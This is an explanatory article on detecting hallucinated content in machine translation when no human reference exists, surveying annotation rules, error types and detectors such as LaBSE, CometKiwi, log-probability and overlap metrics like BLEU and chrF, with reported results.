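# Telling Hallucination from Faithful Translation When No Reference Text Exists

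## What makes a fluent translation a hallucination?

Machine translation is the automatic translation of text into another language. Specialised neural networks long did most of this work, and large language models, the general-purpose systems behind products such as ChatGPT and Gemini, now do much of it. Both sometimes produce a hallucination, which is translated content that has no basis in the original text (the source), even if it reads well. An evaluator can find invented passages fairly easily by scoring the output against a reference, which is a trusted human translation of the source, but people mostly use machine translation because no human translation exists.

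This judgement is hard to make in Santali, an Indian language with little text available for training models. *On Non-interactive Evaluation of Animal Communication Translators* (Paradise, Gruber and Kalai, 2025) prints the openings of three English versions of one Santali Wikipedia article, each by a different model. The first is about the Sarna faith, an indigenous religion, and gives the number of its believers in the 2011 census. The second describes a railway line between Patna Junction and Digha Ghat, which the British built in 1862. The third is about wild animals and the bravery that forest children learn from living near them. A reader who doesn't know Santali has no good way to tell which version is faithful to the article.

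The version about the railway line is the right one. GPT-5 wrote it, while GPT-4 made up the text about the faith and GPT-3.5-turbo made up the one about animals. But in GPT-5's version passenger trains start running in 1974, while on the English Wikipedia page they stop that year. Wikipedia pages in two languages are not direct translations of each other, so only someone who reads Santali could tell whether GPT-5 mistranslated the sentence or the Santali article differs from the English one.

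### The annotators' rule

A translation is fluent if it reads like competent writing in its own language, which depends only on the output. Faithfulness also depends on the source, because a faithful translation keeps the source's meaning, whether or not it follows the wording. A mistranslation renders something in the source wrongly, an omission leaves something out, and a hallucination adds something that was never there. In *Looking for a Needle in a Haystack*, Guerreiro, Voita and Martins (2022) count a translation as a hallucination only if it is detached from the source. On their account, a wrong name or date can be a critical error but is not a hallucination, because it is a bad attempt at translating something that is there.

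In *HalOmi* (Dale, Voita and colleagues, 2023), a collection of machine translations in 18 language directions, professional translators marked a word as hallucinated if nothing in the source corresponded to it. In doubtful cases, they asked whether the source word and the output word belonged to a common category of meaning, whether there was a semantic connection between them, and whether one could come up with a reasonable theory of how the first led to the second. If the answer to any of these questions was yes, they treated the word as a mistranslation rather than a hallucination. They then graded severity by the number of hallucinated words. One or two made a word-level hallucination, and three or more made a partial one. In a full hallucination, at most one or two words had any basis in the source.

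The rule is workable, but it also covers additions that would hardly mislead anyone. One English sentence in the collection mentions a "Speaker of the House", and the Spanish output has "Cámara de Representantes", the Spanish name of that body. The annotators marked "de Representantes" as hallucinated. They also marked "amigo" where the model had translated "Bye" as "Hasta luego, amigo".

Some far more dangerous errors count only as mistranslations. In *Is Machine Translation Ready for the Next Crisis or Pandemic?*, Bansal, Lewis and colleagues (2026) tested commercial systems on sentences about COVID-19. One sentence in Kanuri, a language of the Lake Chad region, reports that Turkey seized ventilators destined for Spain. Gemini's translation says that Turkey is sending ventilators to Spain, "which has been hit hard by the world pandemic". Under the rule, the closing remark about the pandemic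 is a hallucination and the reversed verb is not, though the verb would matter more to an aid worker. Translating from Nigerian Fulfulde, Gemini several times wrote "frog" where the reference has "fever". The two words are unrelated in meaning and category, but the consistency of the swap suggests that a particular source word lies behind it, which is perhaps enough of a theory to answer yes to the third question.

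Researchers have not agreed on which translation errors count as hallucinations. *Fact over Fiction* (2026), on Sinhala–English translation, counts swapped antonyms and inverted logic as "fluent hallucinations", and swapped names and distorted numbers as strongly detached hallucinations. *Finding the Translation Switch* (2026) uses a broader definition that includes any failure to follow the instruction to translate, such as leaving text in the source language. A published hallucination rate therefore means little unless the reader knows which errors it includes.

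### Types of hallucination

Hallucinations are usually classified first by how much of the output is detached, or unrelated to the source. Guerreiro, Voita and Martins separated full from strong detachment and treated repetition as its own type. In *Fabricator or dynamic translator?* (2026), Vasileva and Sim of the translation company Language Weaver added a category for very small inventions because the existing categories did not fit what they were finding in language model output.

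| Type | Source text | Output | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated words | A German definition of aporia, an impasse in reasoning | "Aporia is the name of aporia, which is the name of aporia" | Guerreiro, Voita and Martins |
| Fully detached | A German invitation to open the windows and admire the view | "The staff were very friendly and helpful" | Guerreiro, Voita and Martins |
| Strongly detached | A German complaint about the price of bus and underground tickets in Stockholm | A hotel in the centre of Stockholm, near the station | Guerreiro, Voita and Martins |
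| Partially detached | A Dinka report of drive-in tests in several large cities | Many people took the test and "were all remembered in prayer" | Bansal and colleagues |
| Minimally detached | An English warning about "its" nuclear and missile programme | A Dutch warning about North Korea's programme | Vasileva and Sim |
| Wrong language | English sentences for translation into Kurmanji Kurdish | Sentences in Sorani Kurdish | Bansal and colleagues |
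| Refusal or commentary | "1/3", for translation into Japanese | A remark that a fraction needs no translation | Vasileva and Sim |

The last two types don't fit the definition well. A Sorani sentence may be faithful to the source but useless to a reader of Kurmanji, and a refusal contains no invented content about the source. Many researchers count both types anyway because they will appear among the outputs a detector has to check in practice. They are also easier to handle than the other types, since a language identification program can catch output in the wrong language and most refusals are obvious.

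### From breakdowns to plausible additions

Older systems tended to fail in obvious ways, such as repeating a word or falling back on a stock sentence. Vasileva and Sim found the line about friendly staff 104 times in the German–English collection it comes from, each time as the output for a different sentence, and it cannot have been the right translation of them all.

Language models fail differently from conventional translation models. In *Hallucinations in Large Multilingual Translation Models*, Guerreiro, Alves and colleagues (2023) gave ChatGPT and a family of conventional models sentences slightly damaged by misspellings or wrong capitals. The conventional models often produced repeating characters, but ChatGPT never did. It mostly produced text in the wrong language, text that continued beyond the source, or failed attempts, such as a reply that an English sentence could not be translated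 into Vietnamese.

Vasileva and Sim worry about additions that are harder to notice than any of these. Their company uses quality estimation (QE), in which a trained model predicts the quality of a translation from the source and the output alone. They noticed that the QE model rated some translations as good when they deserved only "adequate", and found that these translations contained words with no equivalent in the source. One Italian output turned a view of the sea into a breathtaking view of the sea, and another turned a large colour screen into a large and bright one. Both additions suit the context, so an editor checking whether the Italian made sense would pass them. The addition in the Dutch example above names a country as a grave threat to world peace, which the source sentence did not do.

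This shift has happened mainly in languages with plenty of training text. In low-resource languages, which have little, models still invent whole translations. Given a Kanuri sentence on sunset clauses for surveillance powers, GPT-5.4 wrote that people have ten fingers and ten toes. Bansal and colleagues often found that every translation in a set of medical conversations was invented. They also asked four people to rate Gemini's translations from Dinka, a language of South Sudan. Depending on the rater, 38 to 60 per cent of the sentences had critical errors. For Hindi, none of the four found critical errors in more than 2.4 per cent. An evaluator should expect small additions in Italian and complete fabrications in Dinka, and a method that catches one kind of error may well miss the other.

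### Why the output alone gives so little away

A neural translator writes one word at a time. *Prevent the Language Model from being Overconfident in Neural Machine Translation* (2021) gives the standard formula for the probability of a translation **y** of a source **x**:

$$P(\mathbf{y}\mid\mathbf{x})=\prod_{t=1}^{T}p(y_t\mid y_{<t},\mathbf{x})$$

Here *y<sub>t</sub>* is the word at position *t*, *y<sub><t</sub>* stands for all the words before it, and *T* is the length of the translation. Each new word depends on both the source and the preceding words. The preceding words are enough for fluency, since a plain language model has the same formula without **x** and still produces good prose. A translation model is in effect a language model with a source attached, and when it weights fluency too heavily, it ignores parts of the source.

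*Analyzing the Source and Target Contributions to Predictions in Neural Machine Translation* (2020) measures this balance by splitting the influence on each new word into a share from the source and a share from the translation so far, which sum to one. The source's share normally falls as the sentence grows, because there is less uncertainty about which source words to use next and keeping the sentence fluent takes more work. It becomes a problem when the source contributes too little to determine the content.

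One of Gemini's Kanuri translations looks like a case of this. The source sentence says that Panama has made face masks obligatory outdoors, but the output is about the Panama Papers and how rich people hide their assets. Only the word "Panama" carried over from the source, and the rest seems to come from what often appears with that word in English.

For language models, a low contribution from the source text indicates hallucination only in some cases, according to *Analyzing Context Contributions in LLM-based Machine Translation* (2024), because the model may be drawing on other relevant material in its prompt, such as sample translations. Makers of commercial systems also do not usually expose the internal quantities needed to measure this contribution. Guerreiro, Alves and colleagues had to leave ChatGPT out of part of their study for that reason.

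So the evaluator is left with the text, and good English is poor evidence of a good translation. Dale and colleagues excluded garbled outputs from their collection partly because anyone can recognise garbled text without the source, whereas a translation counts as a hallucination only in relation to its source. *Evaluating LLM-Based Translation of a Low-Resource Technical Language* (2026) tested three commercial models on the Greek physician Galen and reached a similar conclusion. The models' translations of expository prose were broadly reliable for the main claims, but around technical terms the fluent English could hide serious errors from anyone without Greek.

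Language models can also miss hallucinations when they score translations without a reference. Paradise and colleagues had a language model score translations of whole Wikipedia articles from low-resource languages in this way. For both GPT-5 and the weaker GPT-4o-mini, more than 94 per cent of translations scored at least 90 out of 100. When they then scored these high-rated translations against the English Wikipedia pages, many of GPT-4o-mini's got zero, meaning that none of the meaning survived. The English pages are imperfect references, but differences between the two Wikipedia articles are unlikely to explain a score that low.

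### Measures and signals

Detection experiments often use three measures. Precision is the share of flagged translations that are hallucinations. Recall is the share of hallucinations that the detector flags. Correlation measures, on a scale from −1 to 1, how closely two sets of scores, such as a detector's and a human judge's, rise and fall together.

In one of Vasileva and Sim's tests, 22 of 197 English–Italian translations contained small additions. A detector that looked for Italian words with no counterpart in the English caught 17 of them, a recall of 0.77. It also flagged 59 translations that the annotators had not marked, so its precision was 17 out of 76, or 0.22.

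False alarms of this kind matter more when hallucinations are rarer, and in well-resourced languages hallucinations are very rare. *Mitigating Hallucinated Translations in Large Language Models with Hallucination-focused Preference Optimization* (2025) notes that gathering enough natural examples for training means translating huge amounts of text. Guerreiro, Voita and Martins used several detection methods to pick 3,415 suspicious translations out of about 1.3 million, and professional translators found 294 hallucinations among them. About 60 per cent of the suspicious translations were correct. Because hallucinations are so rare, a score may also correlate closely with translation quality overall and still miss most of the few outputs that are entirely invented.

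Without a reference, an evaluator can still draw on these signals:

- Direct comparison of source and output, through QE or through cross-lingual embeddings, lists of numbers that lie close together when sentences in different languages mean the same.
- Shared wording between the output and a pseudo-reference, a second machine translation that stands in for the human one.
- Agreement in meaning between translators that work independently of each other.
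- Round-trip translation, which takes the output back into the source language for comparison with the original.
- The verdict of a language model that reads source and output and acts as judge.
- The shuffle test, a check of whether the translated parts make more sense in their original order than rearranged.

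## Can a translation be compared directly with its source?

A source and its translation usually have few words in common, so a program has to compare them by something other than shared words. One approach turns both sentences into numbers that depend on their meaning. Others test whether each sentence follows from the other, or predict the score a human judge would give the pair. An evaluator who runs the translation model can also use its internal values to measure its confidence and how much the translation depended on the source.

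### Cross-lingual embeddings

The list of numbers in an embedding is also called a vector, and the program that produces it is called an encoder. The encoder's training determines which sentences get similar vectors.

In *Massively Multilingual Sentence Embeddings for Zero-Shot Cross-Lingual Transfer and Beyond*, Artetxe and Schwenk (2018) trained an encoder called LASER for 93 languages as half of a translation system. The encoder compressed each sentence into 1,024 numbers. A second network, the decoder, produced the English or Spanish translation from those numbers alone, so they had to carry the sentence's meaning. The encoder received no label for the input language, which encouraged it to treat all languages alike. Artetxe and Schwenk trained the system on 223 million sentence pairs, then discarded the decoder and kept the encoder.

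The training of LaBSE, which Feng, Yang and colleagues (2020) describe in *Language-agnostic BERT Sentence Embedding*, is closer to hallucination detection. LaBSE learned from 6 billion translation pairs in batches of 4,096. For each source sentence, it had to pick out the true translation from all the translations in the batch. Training minimises the average of this quantity over all the source sentences in the batch:

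$$\ell_i=-\log\frac{e^{s_{ii}-m}}{e^{s_{ii}-m}+\sum_{j\neq i}e^{s_{ij}}}$$

Here *s<sub>ij</sub>* is the similarity between the vectors of source sentence *i* and translation *j*, so *s<sub>ii</sub>* belongs to a true pair. The fraction approaches one, and its logarithm approaches zero, when the true translation is much more similar to the source than any of the others. The margin *m*, which Feng and colleagues set at 0.3, lowers the true translation's score, so its similarity to the source has to be clearly higher than that of the others. A second term makes the same comparison from translation to source. The trained encoder gives each sentence a vector of 768 numbers.

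To compare a source vector **u** with an output vector **v**, the evaluator calculates the cosine of the angle between them:

$$\cos(\mathbf{u},\mathbf{v})=\frac{\sum_k u_k v_k}{\sqrt{\sum_k u_k^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_k v_k^2}}$$

Suppose vectors had three numbers instead of 768, with (3, 4, 0) for the source, (4, 3, 0) for a faithful translation and (0, 3, 4) for an invented one. Each vector has length 5. For the faithful translation, the numerator is 3×4 + 4×3 + 0×0 = 24, and dividing by 5×5 gives a cosine of 0.96. For the invented one, the numerator is 12 and the cosine is 0.48.

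The evaluator has to decide how low a cosine is too low, because a cosine is not a probability. *Fact over Fiction* treats a LaBSE cosine below 0.80 as a sign that the meanings diverge. *Multi-Hypothesis Distillation of Multilingual Neural Translation Models for Low-Resource Languages* (2025) uses a more careful method, with newer embeddings called SONAR. It shuffles a set of reference translations and compares them with the originals to find how unrelated sentences typically score. An evaluator without references could get a similar baseline by pairing each output with the wrong source.

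The encoder also has to handle the language. Artetxe and Schwenk used LASER to find each sentence's translation among up to 1,000 candidates. It picked the wrong one about 1 per cent of the time for German, which had 8.7 million training sentences, and more than 93 per cent of the time for Irish, which had 732. On the same test, LaBSE raised the average accuracy over 112 languages from 65.5 to 83.7 per cent, but that average doesn't show how poorly it does on the worst of them. In a low-resource language, a low cosine may mean only that the encoder represents the source badly. A small retrieval test of this kind, with translation pairs from any text, would show whether it does.

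### Inference models

An inference model takes two sentences and decides whether the first entails the second, contradicts it or does neither. To make this a multilingual task, professional translators put 7,500 English examples into 14 other languages, in a collection called XNLI. A model trained on such data can take a source sentence in one language and an output in another. In the experiments described below, the score was the product of two probabilities:

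$$s(x,y)=P(x\Rightarrow y)\times P(y\Rightarrow x)$$

If the translation is faithful, the source and output entail each other, and both probabilities should be near one. If the output adds a claim, the source no longer entails the output, although the output may still entail the source. Probabilities of 0.1 and 0.95 would give a score of 0.095, their product. An omission lowers the second probability instead and has the same effect on the score, so telling additions from omissions requires looking at the two probabilities separately.

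*Can LLMs Detect Intrinsic Hallucinations in Paraphrasing and Machine Translation?* (2025) uses the first of these directions, defining a hallucination as any output that the source does not entail. This definition is broader than the annotators' rule in the previous section, since even a wrong date counts as a hallucination.

### Trained quality estimation

QE models learn from translations that people have already scored. CometKiwi, which Rei, Treviso and colleagues (2022) present in *CometKiwi*, joins the source and the output into one sequence and passes them through a single encoder. It can therefore relate individual words of the output to individual words of the source, whereas LaBSE and LASER process each sentence separately and compare only the results. A small network then turns the encoder's result into a score. Training reduces the squared difference between this score ŷ and the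 human score *y*, and some versions also learn to tag each output word as OK or BAD:

$$\mathcal{L}=\lambda_s\,\tfrac{1}{2}(y-\hat{y})^2+\lambda_w\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{word}}$$

The two λ values set how much each task counts. Rei and colleagues started from 657,000 scored translations in 24 language pairs and adapted the model to work without references. The correlation between the model's ranking of translations and the human ranking varied by language pair, from 0.87 for Romanian–English to 0.38 for English–Japanese, with Sinhala–English at 0.59.

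Later QE models give more detail or use larger language models. xCOMET gives an overall score and marks the spans it identifies as errors, according to *Crosslingual Optimized Metric for Translation Assessment of Indian Languages* (2025). An evaluator can then check the marked words first. MetricX-25, from Google Translate, predicts a score on a scale where a minor error usually counts for one point and a major error for five. Juraska, Domhan and colleagues built it on Gemma 3, an open-weight language model with 12 billion parameters (*MetricX-25 and GemSpanEval*, 2025). Its input includes the names of both languages, which may help with a known weakness of QE models, which can give higher scores to output in the wrong language.

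These models judge ordinary differences in quality almost as well without a reference. On English–German translations, MetricX-25 agreed with human raters on 55.5 per cent of pairwise comparisons with a reference and 54.8 per cent without one. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) compares many metrics, including several that use references. A large version of CometKiwi, which uses the source but no reference, came first or second on all of the paper's five measures.

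But a model that ranks ordinary translations well can still be bad at detecting invented ones. Juraska and colleagues added synthetic examples to the training data because the human-scored collections contain too few examples of some kinds of bad translation, including fluent text unrelated to the source. An earlier QE model trained without such examples had done badly on hallucinations in 2022.

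### Searching 1.3 million translations

That result comes from Guerreiro, Voita and Martins, who collected the suspicious German–English translations introduced in the previous section. They trained a fairly small translation model on two thirds of a set of 5.8 million sentence pairs. They removed badly matched pairs from the remaining third and had the model translate the German sentences that were left.

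They then ran ten detectors over these translations. From each detector they took the 250 translations with the worst scores and another 250 from roughly the worst 0.4 per cent. Two translators labelled the selected translations by answering yes-or-no questions about each type of error. They found 118 fully detached hallucinations, 90 strongly detached ones and 86 with repetition. On a sample that both labelled, the translators agreed almost perfectly about full detachment and repetition but only moderately about strong detachment. Scores for strongly detached hallucinations therefore rest on less certain labels.

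Some of the detectors looked for obvious symptoms. One flagged outputs that repeated a phrase far more often than the source did. It made no false alarms but caught only 32 of the 86 repetitive hallucinations. Another flagged identical translations of different sources. It found 7 of the 118 fully detached hallucinations but also flagged 18 correct translations.

Two detectors used attention, the weights that a translation model places on each source word as it writes. The first flagged translations for which most of this weight fell on the marker at the end of the source sentence. Almost all of these translations were correct, although researchers had long suspected that the pattern was a sign of hallucination. The second counted the source words that received very little weight. It worked much better, but the simpler measure of the model's confidence had already caught most of the hallucinations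 that this count found.

A classifier trained on artificially corrupted translations did badly too, and most of the translations it flagged were correct. Guerreiro, Voita and Martins suggest that its training examples, which were small substitutions in otherwise good text, looked like harmless synonyms and nothing like real hallucinations.

### Why QE failed and confidence worked

The QE model in this comparison was COMET-QE, a predecessor of CometKiwi. *Unbabel's Participation in the WMT20 Metrics Shared Task* (2020) describes the family of metrics it belongs to, which turn each text into a vector and use a network trained to predict a human score from the vectors. Most of the translations COMET-QE flagged contained errors, but few were hallucinations. It found fewer than half as many hallucinations as COMET, the version that uses a reference. It matched COMET only on repetition and missed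 almost all the fully detached hallucinations.

This is probably because QE models were trained mainly on translations of reasonable quality. A model trained on few completely unrelated translations has little basis for scoring one below a translation with a wrong preposition. This matters if an evaluator uses QE to filter out false alarms. When Guerreiro, Voita and Martins kept only the translations that both COMET-QE and the best detector had flagged, they lost nearly 80 per cent of the hallucinations the detector had found alone.

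That best detector was the translating model's own average log-probability:

$$\frac{\log P(\mathbf{y}\mid\mathbf{x})}{T}$$

Here *P* is the translation probability from the previous section and *T* is the number of words (strictly, word pieces). The logarithm turns the product of the word probabilities into a sum, and dividing by *T* gives an average per word. Without the division, long translations would always look doubtful, because each extra word lowers the total probability. If a model gives each word a probability of 0.9, the average is −0.11. If it gives each word 0.3, the average is −1.20, and the translation is more suspect.

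Log-probability detected hallucinations about as well as COMET did with a reference. It also takes almost no extra computation, because the model calculates these probabilities anyway. The result suggests that this model usually assigned low probability to its output when it hallucinated.

The model's hallucinations were also unstable. For 200 of the translations that log-probability had flagged, Guerreiro, Voita and Martins generated ten alternatives each by randomly switching off parts of the network, then used COMET-QE to choose the best. The share of correct translations rose from 33 to 85 per cent. Most of the hallucinations thus seem to have come from chance during generation, because the same model could produce a correct translation on another attempt. COMET-QE also chose better alternatives than log-probability did, so it could evidently pick the best of several candidates even though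 it could not separate a terrible translation from a mediocre one.

The ten detectors also selected the data on which they were compared. A hallucination that none of them ranked as suspicious would be missing from the 3,415 translations unless it was included by chance, so nobody knows how many were missed. Fluent hallucinations that the model generated with confidence are the most likely to be missing.

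### Embeddings and inference on the same translations

A confident model may still be ignoring the source. Dale, Voita and colleagues (2022), in *Detecting and Mitigating Hallucinations in Machine Translation*, therefore measured how much the source contributed to each translation. Their method, ALTI+, treats the result of each layer of the network as a sum of parts that come from individual input words. By following these parts through the layers, it calculates how much each source word and each preceding output word contributed to a new word. Dale and colleagues added up the source's shares for each output word and averaged the totals over the whole translation:

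$$C=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{i=1}^{n}c_t(x_i)$$

Here *c<sub>t</sub>(x<sub>i</sub>)* is the relative contribution of source word *i* to output word *t*. A low *C* means the model relied mostly on the words it had already written.

They compared this with the two-way entailment score, LaBSE and a later version of LASER. One of their measures was AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen hallucination gets a worse score than a randomly chosen translation that is not one. Guessing gives 50 per cent and a perfect detector gives 100. They also measured each detector's precision when it was set to catch 90 per cent of the hallucinations.

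| Detector | What it needs | AUROC, all hallucinations | Precision, all hallucinations | AUROC, fully detached | Precision, fully detached |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| chrF | Reference | 75.4 | 14.4 | 89.6 | 16.6 |
| COMET | Reference | 83.4 | 19.2 | 87.7 | 12.6 |
| Log-probability | Translation model | 83.0 | 13.9 | 93.5 | 31.0 |
| Source contribution | Translation model | 84.9 | 12.5 | 98.7 | 67.4 |
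| COMET-QE | Source and output | 70.2 | 14.2 | 66.1 | 6.0 |
| LASER | Source and output | 79.4 | 14.4 | 91.2 | 20.8 |
| LaBSE | Source and output | 91.7 | 25.9 | 98.5 | 70.3 |
| Two-way entailment | Source and output | 90.9 | 24.1 | 98.7 | 60.4 |

LaBSE and the entailment score, which compare a translation directly with its source, did better on these data than either metric that used a reference. Source contribution detected fully detached hallucinations about as well as they did, but was much weaker on other hallucinations. It is averaged over all the words, so a translated passage can hide an invented one.

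Dale and colleagues attribute the gap between LaBSE and LASER to training, in which LaBSE had to rank a true translation above wrong ones. LaBSE was the only detector that clearly scored full hallucinations below partial ones and partial ones below everything else. The entailment scores clustered near zero and one, which separates hallucinations from correct translations but does little to show how serious an error is. The entailment score also flagged many incomplete translations, as one would expect of a test that checks entailment in both directions.

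A precision of 25.9 per cent is still low. Dale and colleagues count 323 hallucinations in the collection, slightly more than the original 294. Catching 90 per cent of them with LaBSE would mean checking about 1,120 translations, and about 830 of those would be false alarms. Ordinary output should cause fewer false alarms because most of its sentences are unremarkable, but it also contains far fewer hallucinations.

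### Patterns of attention and influence

Guerreiro, Colombo and colleagues (2022) returned to attention in *Optimal Transport for Unsupervised Hallucination Detection in Neural Machine Translation*, with a less specific idea of what a bad pattern looks like. They average the attention that each source word receives over the whole translation and measure how far the result is from normal. Their measure is the Wasserstein distance, the least work needed to turn one distribution into another, as if both were piles of earth.

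Their simplest detector measures how far the attention pattern is from an even one, using half the sum of the absolute differences. If four source words receive 85, 5, 5 and 5 per cent of the attention, the distance from an even 25 per cent each is ½ × (0.60 + 0.20 + 0.20 + 0.20) = 0.60. For shares of 30, 20, 30 and 20 per cent, it is 0.10. A second detector compares the pattern with those from good translations of similar length and averages the four smallest distances. The final version uses the first detector to catch extreme cases and the second for everything else.

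Guerreiro, Colombo and colleagues tested this combination on the same German–English data and also give AUROC scores for each type of hallucination:

| Detector | Fully detached | Strongly detached | Repetition |
|---|---|---|---|
| LaBSE | 98.9 | 89.7 | 84.6 |
| CometKiwi | 87.8 | 81.8 | 93.0 |
| Log-probability | 95.6 | 80.2 | 71.1 |
| Optimal transport | 96.6 | 78.9 | 85.7 |

For all types together, optimal transport scored 87.2, better than log-probability at 83.4 but behind LaBSE at 91.7. CometKiwi scored 87.0, far above COMET-QE's 70.2. CometKiwi's training data included human scores for some very poor translations and hallucinations, which fits the explanation that COMET-QE was trained on too few of them. CometKiwi was also the best of the four at detecting repetition. LaBSE was weaker there, perhaps because repeating a phrase does not move the translation's vector far from the source's.

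In *Understanding and Detecting Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation via Model Introspection*, Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2023) traced how much each source word contributed to each output word. They made a model hallucinate by misspelling words in the source, capitalising them or inserting a random one. In a normal translation, the influence moves from one source word to another as the sentence proceeds. In the hallucinations, it stayed on much the same few words throughout, often those at the start of the source. The total contribution of the source was slightly higher than normal, which is some evidence against the idea that hallucinations come from ignoring the source. The model may instead depend on a small part of it, as when Gemini kept only the word "Panama" from a sentence about face masks.

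Xu and colleagues turned this into a classifier with fewer than 400 parameters and tested it on real hallucinations in German–English legal texts and English–Chinese talks. Its AUROC was 91.4 for the legal texts and 96.5 for the talks. COMET-QE scored 82.4 and 89.4, and LASER scored 89.5 and 75.3, so neither of those two beat the other on both tests.

The translation model's own probability was a very poor detector, scoring 37.7 on the legal texts, which is worse than guessing, and 49.8 on the talks. Xu and colleagues found that the model gave low probabilities to faithful translations with rare words and high ones to hallucinations made of common words. Both of their tests used material unlike the model's training data, whereas Guerreiro, Voita and Martins had tested on sentences from the same collection as their model's training data. Log-probability seems to detect hallucinations well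 when the text resembles the training data, but poorly when a model trained on news translates legislation.

Even the better detectors raised many false alarms when hallucinations were rare. Xu and colleagues ran three of them on translations of 10,000 English news sentences and examined the 20 translations that each detector rated most suspicious. Between seven and nine of each 20 were hallucinations, but requiring two detectors to agree raised precision considerably.

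### Do these results hold for newer systems?

The model behind the German–English data has about 77 million parameters and predates the widespread use of language models. Its hallucinations were mostly gross, like the sentence about friendly hotel staff. Guerreiro, Colombo and colleagues saw similar trends for Romanian–English and Nepali–English, but those translations also came from older systems. The evidence for the scores is therefore strongest for translations that are mostly invented. Such translations still occur in low-resource languages, where the encoders are often weakest.

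Log-probability, attention and source contribution are often unavailable for commercial systems. An evaluator can partly replace the missing log-probability by passing the finished translation through an open translation model and calculating the probability that this model would have given each word. *Fact over Fiction* does this to score its artificially damaged Sinhala–English translations, and reports an AUROC of 88.0, about the same as LaBSE's 88.2. But because the probabilities come from the open model, the method may give a low score to a good translation that this weaker model would not have produced.

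The same study, from October 2026, suggests that log-probability may become less useful as systems improve. Its detector labels each English word as supported by the Sinhala source or not, after training on sentences with swapped names, changed numbers and similar errors. On such errors, its AUROC was 97.2. The detector uses the source, since it flagged only 4.5 per cent of faithful translations when they were paired with the right Sinhala sentence, but all of them when they were paired with the wrong one.

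The detector was then run on 1,485 sentences from each of eight translation systems, none of them a chat model. It flagged between 51 and 433 translations per system. For the weakest systems, flagged translations tended to have a low log-probability (the correlation between log-probability and the share of flagged words was as strong as −0.44). For the two strongest, the correlation was only −0.10 and −0.13, so many of their flagged translations were generated with confidence. Between 22 and 97 of the flagged translations per system had normal confidence and a high LaBSE cosine.

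No human checked these cases, and some are surely false alarms. The detector tends to flag harmless synonyms, such as "stated" for "said". A high score on artificial errors also doesn't guarantee good performance elsewhere. Xu and colleagues trained a large classifier on synthetic hallucinations, and it scored 93.3 on the English–Chinese talks but 45.6 on the German–English legal texts.

Embeddings have a different weakness. Two sentences on the same topic can have similar vectors even when their meanings differ. The complaint about ticket prices in Stockholm and the hotel description that replaced it are both about travel in that city, so their vectors will probably be closer than those of two random sentences. In tests by Guerreiro, Colombo and colleagues, a LaBSE threshold that caught 90 per cent of fully detached hallucinations falsely flagged 0.5 per cent of the other translations, while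 a threshold that caught 90 per cent of strongly detached hallucinations falsely flagged 28.9 per cent.

LaBSE's training may be part of the cause. The wrong translations it learns to reject are those of the other sentences in the batch, most of which will be about something else. It can therefore usually find the right translation by topic alone and seldom has to detect a changed verb or an added adjective. Feng and colleagues tried training with harder wrong translations and saw no further gain, but they tested the model on finding translations, which is easier than finding small errors in them.

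Researchers have begun to adapt these methods to language-model translations. *Mitigating Hallucinated Translations in Large Language Models with Hallucination-focused Preference Optimization* uses BLASER 2.0-QE, which rates the similarity of source and output from 1 for unrelated sentences to 5 for full equivalence. The study collects every language-model translation with a low enough score as an example of what the model should avoid. The method depends on the detector, because a translation is not collected if its invented content barely lowers the score.

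Vasileva and Sim adapted QE instead. Their company's model had been trained on about 850,000 translations in 29 language pairs, produced by both older systems and language models, but it had missed small additions. They trained it further on synthetic examples of such additions in 13 language pairs, then reset the threshold to detect hallucinations rather than mark a level of quality. Most off-the-shelf QE models have not been trained to detect such small additions, so a high score from one is weak evidence that a language model has added nothing.

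## How much does shared wording reveal?

Overlap measures count the words or character sequences that two texts share. They are much simpler than QE models or embeddings, since they need no training and anyone can check a score by hand. *Puns Lost in Translation* (2026), a paper on translating wordplay, still describes them as efficient and widely adopted. But the two texts have to be in the same language, which usually means comparing the output with a reference. An evaluator without a reference needs some other text in its place.

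### BLEU and chrF

Papineni, Roukos and colleagues (2002), in *BLEU*, introduced the best-known overlap measure. It counts n-grams, which are runs of *n* consecutive words. For each length from one to four words, the precision *p<sub>n</sub>* is the share of the output's n-grams that also occur in the reference. Each occurrence in the reference can match only once. Without this rule, an output consisting of "the" seven times would score 7/7 against "The cat is on the mat". With the rule it scores 2/7. BLEU combines the four precisions and lowers the score of short outputs:

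$$\text{BLEU}=B\,(p_1\,p_2\,p_3\,p_4)^{1/4},\qquad B=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } c>r\\ e^{\,1-r/c} & \text{if } c\le r\end{cases}$$

Here *c* is the length of the output and *r* the length of the reference. Without the factor *B*, a two-word output such as "of the" could get perfect precision for single words and pairs.

Papineni and colleagues designed BLEU for whole test sets and warned that its scores for single sentences often differ from human judgement. For example, if the reference has "economy of East Asia", a system that writes "East Asian economy" loses most of its longer matches. Good translations also score well below the maximum of 1. In their test, a human translator scored 0.26 against two references and 0.35 against four.

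The other common measure, chrF, uses characters instead of words. It averages precision (*P*) over sequences of one to six characters and does the same for recall (*R*), the share of the reference's sequences that the output contains:

$$\text{chrF}=\frac{(1+\beta^2)\,P\,R}{\beta^2 P+R}$$

chrF compares character sequences, so it can give credit for different inflections of the same word. "Postpones" and "postponed" don't match as words, but their chrF is 0.83. Language Weaver's *chrF (character n-gram F-score)* gives the usual setting as β = 2, which makes recall count for more than precision.

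Synonyms remain a problem because they are usually spelled differently. To make training data, *Fact over Fiction* labelled words in altered translations as hallucinated if they did not match the reference, then removed the label from some words with a similar spelling. This cleared "color" when the reference had "colour", but not "said" when it had "stated", which helps explain why the resulting detector flags harmless synonyms. A looser spelling rule would not have helped much, because in a sample of 20 words that fell just short of the cut-off, 17 were different words, such as "their" and "the".

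### What can replace the reference?

One option is to use a pseudo-reference, and researchers have ranked whole systems by their chrF scores against such texts. Another is round-trip translation, in which the output is translated back and compared with the source.

The third is to compare the output with other attempts by the same system. Guerreiro, Voita and Martins did this to look for German–English hallucinations. They generated ten alternatives for each translation, again by randomly switching off parts of the network, and averaged their overlap with the first version. They measured overlap with METEOR, which also counts matching word stems and synonyms. Low overlap was a fairly good sign of hallucination, but the model's log-probability had already caught most of the cases it found. The method also depends on hallucinations changing from one attempt to the next. Fully detached hallucinations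 were the hardest to correct by trying again, so a system may sometimes produce the same invented sentence repeatedly.

The choice of comparison text greatly affects the score, even among human translations. In *Quality and Quantity of Machine Translation References for Automatic Metrics*, Zouhar and Bojar (2024) scored the same English-to-Czech machine translations against four human translations. On a scale of 0 to 100, average BLEU ranged from 24.2 to 37.1 depending on the reference. The most expensive reference, written by translation scholars who often restructured sentences to sound natural in Czech, produced an average of only 27.3.

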